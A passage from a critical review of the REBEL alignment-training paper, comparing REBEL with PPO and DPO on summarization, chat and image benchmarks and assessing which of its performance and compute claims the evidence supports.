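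Only $\eta=1$ beats PPO, and no other setting beats even iterative DPO. The paper reports no similar search for iterative DPO, which ran with $\beta=0.05$. Since $\beta$ plays the same role as $1/\eta$, this setting corresponds to $\eta=20$, far outside the range in the table. A better $\beta$ might have narrowed the 7-point gap.

Doubling $\eta$ from 1 to 2 nearly halved the divergence in the table, even though a larger $\eta$ should let the policy move further. The four runs rank in the same order by win rate, reward and divergence, so the best setting is the one that moved the policy furthest. The row for $\eta=1$ repeats the three-seed averages, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds for the other rows, so some of the pattern may be noise.

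### A second group's results

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes new training objectives and uses DPO, PPO and REBEL as baselines on the same summarisation task. It also uses 600 test summaries, GPT-4 as the judge and three seeds.

| Size and source | DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, Gao and colleagues | 53.7% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 2.8B, *Beyond RLHF* | 47.3% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| 6.9B, Gao and colleagues | 68.4% | 77.6% (copied) | 78.1% |
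| 6.9B, *Beyond RLHF* | 55.6% | 82.0% | 82.5% |

In the second group's runs, PPO leads by 1.0 point at one size and REBEL by 0.5 at the other, with standard deviations of about 1. This supports the claim that REBEL matches PPO, but not that it beats PPO. Both online methods beat offline DPO by more than 20 points. DPO may have done worse here than in the original partly because of its settings, since both papers list only one value of $\beta$, the same in each, and neither reports a search for a better one.

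The second group could not reproduce the original PPO and REBEL results with one pass over the training prompts, the length that Gao and colleagues list. It needed a million training episodes, or about 8.5 passes. A plot of reward against divergence in the original paper also suggests that its runs were longer than stated. The plot covers 2,000 steps, and with 512 prompts per step that makes 1.02 million episodes, or 8.8 passes over the 117,000 training posts. Unless the plot comes from separate, longer runs, the listed length is wrong. Training REBEL with the listed settings would use only about a ninth of the compute needed to reproduce the results.

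### Time and memory

Gao and colleagues compared each method's time per batch and peak memory using 2.8B-parameter models on A6000 GPUs. They averaged over 100 batches of 512 prompts each.

| Compared with REBEL | Time and peak memory per batch |
|---|---|
| DPO, REINFORCE | Lower |
| Iterative DPO, RLOO with two outputs | Similar |
| PPO, RLOO with four outputs | Higher |

Adapters usually reduce the extra memory that PPO's critic uses, but the adapters in these runs had an unusually high rank of 1,024. This Pythia model has a width of 2,560, and for a 2,560-by-2,560 weight matrix, an adapter of that rank has 5.2 million entries, 80% as many as the matrix itself. With a rank of 16, dropping the critic would have saved much less memory.

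The difference in time is harder to explain. REBEL generates two summaries per prompt and makes four passes over each batch. By the operation count used earlier for PPO, that is 30 units per prompt, slightly more than PPO's 28 with four passes, so REBEL's shorter time must come from something other than the amount of arithmetic. PPO may have been slower because its memory use forced it to process fewer summaries at once.

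Time per batch also doesn't determine how long a method takes to reach a given quality, since a method with faster batches may need more of them. The paper argues that REBEL is more computationally efficient than the two methods with similar win rates, PPO and four-output RLOO. But it measured efficiency at 2.8B and gives RLOO's win rate only at 6.9B, using a figure copied from another source.

*Beyond RLHF* comes closer to a comparison at equal quality. REBEL and PPO reached similar win rates, and each took about 2.5 days on four A100s, or 240 GPU-hours. DPO took about 3 hours, or 12 GPU-hours. These times are rounded and the paper doesn't separate the two model sizes, so REBEL may have used somewhat less compute than PPO, but a large saving is unlikely. REBEL led DPO by more than 20 points but used about 20 times the compute, and neither paper tested DPO with a larger budget.

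### Chat

Gao and colleagues ran two chat experiments, neither of which included PPO. The first has no bearing on the claim about PPO and DPO, because it compared REBEL with a reinforcement-learning method called APA, using a model that APA's designers had published. REBEL scored higher on MT-Bench and on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but lower on the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate (12.8% against APA's 14.2%).

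The second comparison is better designed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five replies to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair. DPO and the first iteration of REBEL trained on the same pairs. REBEL then repeated the process twice with new replies.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
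|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% | 8.11 |
| REBEL, iteration 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5% | 8.13 |
| REBEL, iteration 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4% | 8.07 |
| REBEL, iteration 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 8.01 |

After one iteration, REBEL leads DPO by 3.4 points on the length-controlled score and is nearly level with it on the other three. The two models also scored within 1.2 points of each other on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Further iterations raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered Arena-Hard by about 4 points. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. These runs also had no KL penalty towards the starting model. (The paper's introduction gives a length-controlled score of 30.1% and an MT-Bench score of 8.16 for Llama-3-8B, and neither figure matches any row of this table.)

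The source of the training replies affected the score more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues report that DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs has a length-controlled score of only about 28%. Training on replies generated by the model itself therefore adds about 17 points, compared with 3.4 for switching to REBEL.

The first iteration also may not have done regression in any meaningful sense. The paper reports that $\eta=1$ gave the best results in all its experiments, but its settings for these runs list an $\eta$ of 1,000,000, then 10,000, then 100. If the reward model scores two replies 0.02 apart, REBEL's target for the change in their log-probability ratio is $0.02\,\eta$, which is 20,000 in the first iteration, 200 in the second and 2 in the third. No policy gets close to 20,000. Even a change of 100 would reduce the error only from 0.02 to 0.0199, so each pair keeps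 almost the same weight throughout the first iteration, in proportion to its reward gap. The 3.4-point lead is therefore evidence for giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps, but it provides little evidence about fitting the gaps themselves, which is REBEL's central idea.

Later chat results, shown in the table as AlpacaEval 2 scores, are mixed. *Beyond RLHF* used the same starting model, prompts and reward model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, tested a single offline iteration of REBEL as a baseline for their own method. They tuned every method by training 225 models and choosing the best on a separate validation set, so theirs is the fairest of the three comparisons.

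| Source and set-up | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, REBEL | Ordinary, DPO | Ordinary, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, iteration 1 | 44.9% | 48.3% | 41.6% | 41.8% |
| *Beyond RLHF* | 44.7% | 52.0% | 43.9% | 45.0% |
| Matrenok and colleagues, Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 45.5% |
| The same, Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| The same, Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
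| The same, Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 35.5% |

With equal tuning, REBEL performs about as well as DPO in one setting and worse in three. In *Beyond RLHF*, REBEL leads by 7 points on the length-controlled score but scores lower on Arena-Hard, 39.8% to 45.1%. This pattern resembles the original paper's later iterations more than its first.

Matrenok and colleagues compared DPO and REBEL on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. DPO had the higher pass rate, 30.2% to REBEL's 26.1%, even though REBEL should have its best chance when the size of the reward is informative.

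They did find one advantage for REBEL, whose implicit reward rose much less with reply length than DPO's did. They attribute this to ArmoRM's designers having trained its scores to counteract length, a correction that is lost when the scores are turned into better-or-worse labels. This fits the original chat result, in which REBEL led DPO only after the correction for length.

### Images

The image experiment is much smaller. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a consistency model, which turns noise into an image in a few steps. They used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic score, which runs from 1 to 10, as the reward. They ran each method with three seeds.

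REBEL's reward rose faster than the baseline's early in training, and the two methods finished with similar rewards. The paper calls the baseline PPO, but it has no critic and is a clipped policy gradient much like DDPO, so the experiment can't show whether REBEL matches PPO with a critic. On text, REBEL used less memory than PPO because it dropped the critic, but that reason doesn't apply here.

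The plots measure the early lead in scored images and gradient updates. The paper gives a single running time for both methods, 10 hours on four A6000s, or 40 GPU-hours per run. Both methods were fairly tuned over the same batch sizes and four learning rates. However, the baseline did best at the lowest learning rate, so an even lower one might have suited it better, though probably without making it faster.

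Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the uncertainty. The plots show 95% intervals from resampling the seeds. If each seed contributes one average, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) contains only the lowest value, and the same is true of the highest. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest seed to the highest. A range like that contains the true median only 75% of the time.

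A larger problem is that the experiment used the same aesthetic score for training and testing. Artworks tend to get the highest scores, and both methods changed the model's output from plain pictures of animals to artistic drawings. The experiment shows that REBEL can raise this score, but it did not test whether people preferred the drawings, whether the drawings still matched the prompts, or whether either method made the images less varied.

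Gao and colleagues didn't run DPO on images, although *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) says REBEL outperforms DPO in both language and image generation. Adding an online DPO baseline for images would have been simple. REBEL already generates and scores pairs of images, so they would only have needed to replace its loss with DPO's, as they did for text. At 40 GPU-hours per run, three seeds would take about 120 GPU-hours.

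### Which parts of the claim hold up

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better summaries than offline DPO | Supported | Large leads in two groups' runs, with far more compute than DPO |
| Summaries as good as PPO's | Supported | Equal or better at every size tested, within sampling error |
| Better summaries than PPO | Partly supported | Small leads at 1.4B and 2.8B that a second group did not find |
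| Better chat replies than DPO | Partly supported | Depends on the benchmark, the data and the tuning |
| Less time and memory per batch than PPO | Partly supported | One model size, with very large adapters |
| Image rewards as high as PPO's | Partly supported | One reward, 45 prompts and a baseline without a critic |
| Chat replies as good as PPO's | Untested | No PPO run |
| Images as good as DPO's | Untested | No DPO run |
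| Less compute than PPO for the same quality | Untested | No measurement of quality against GPU-hours in either domain |
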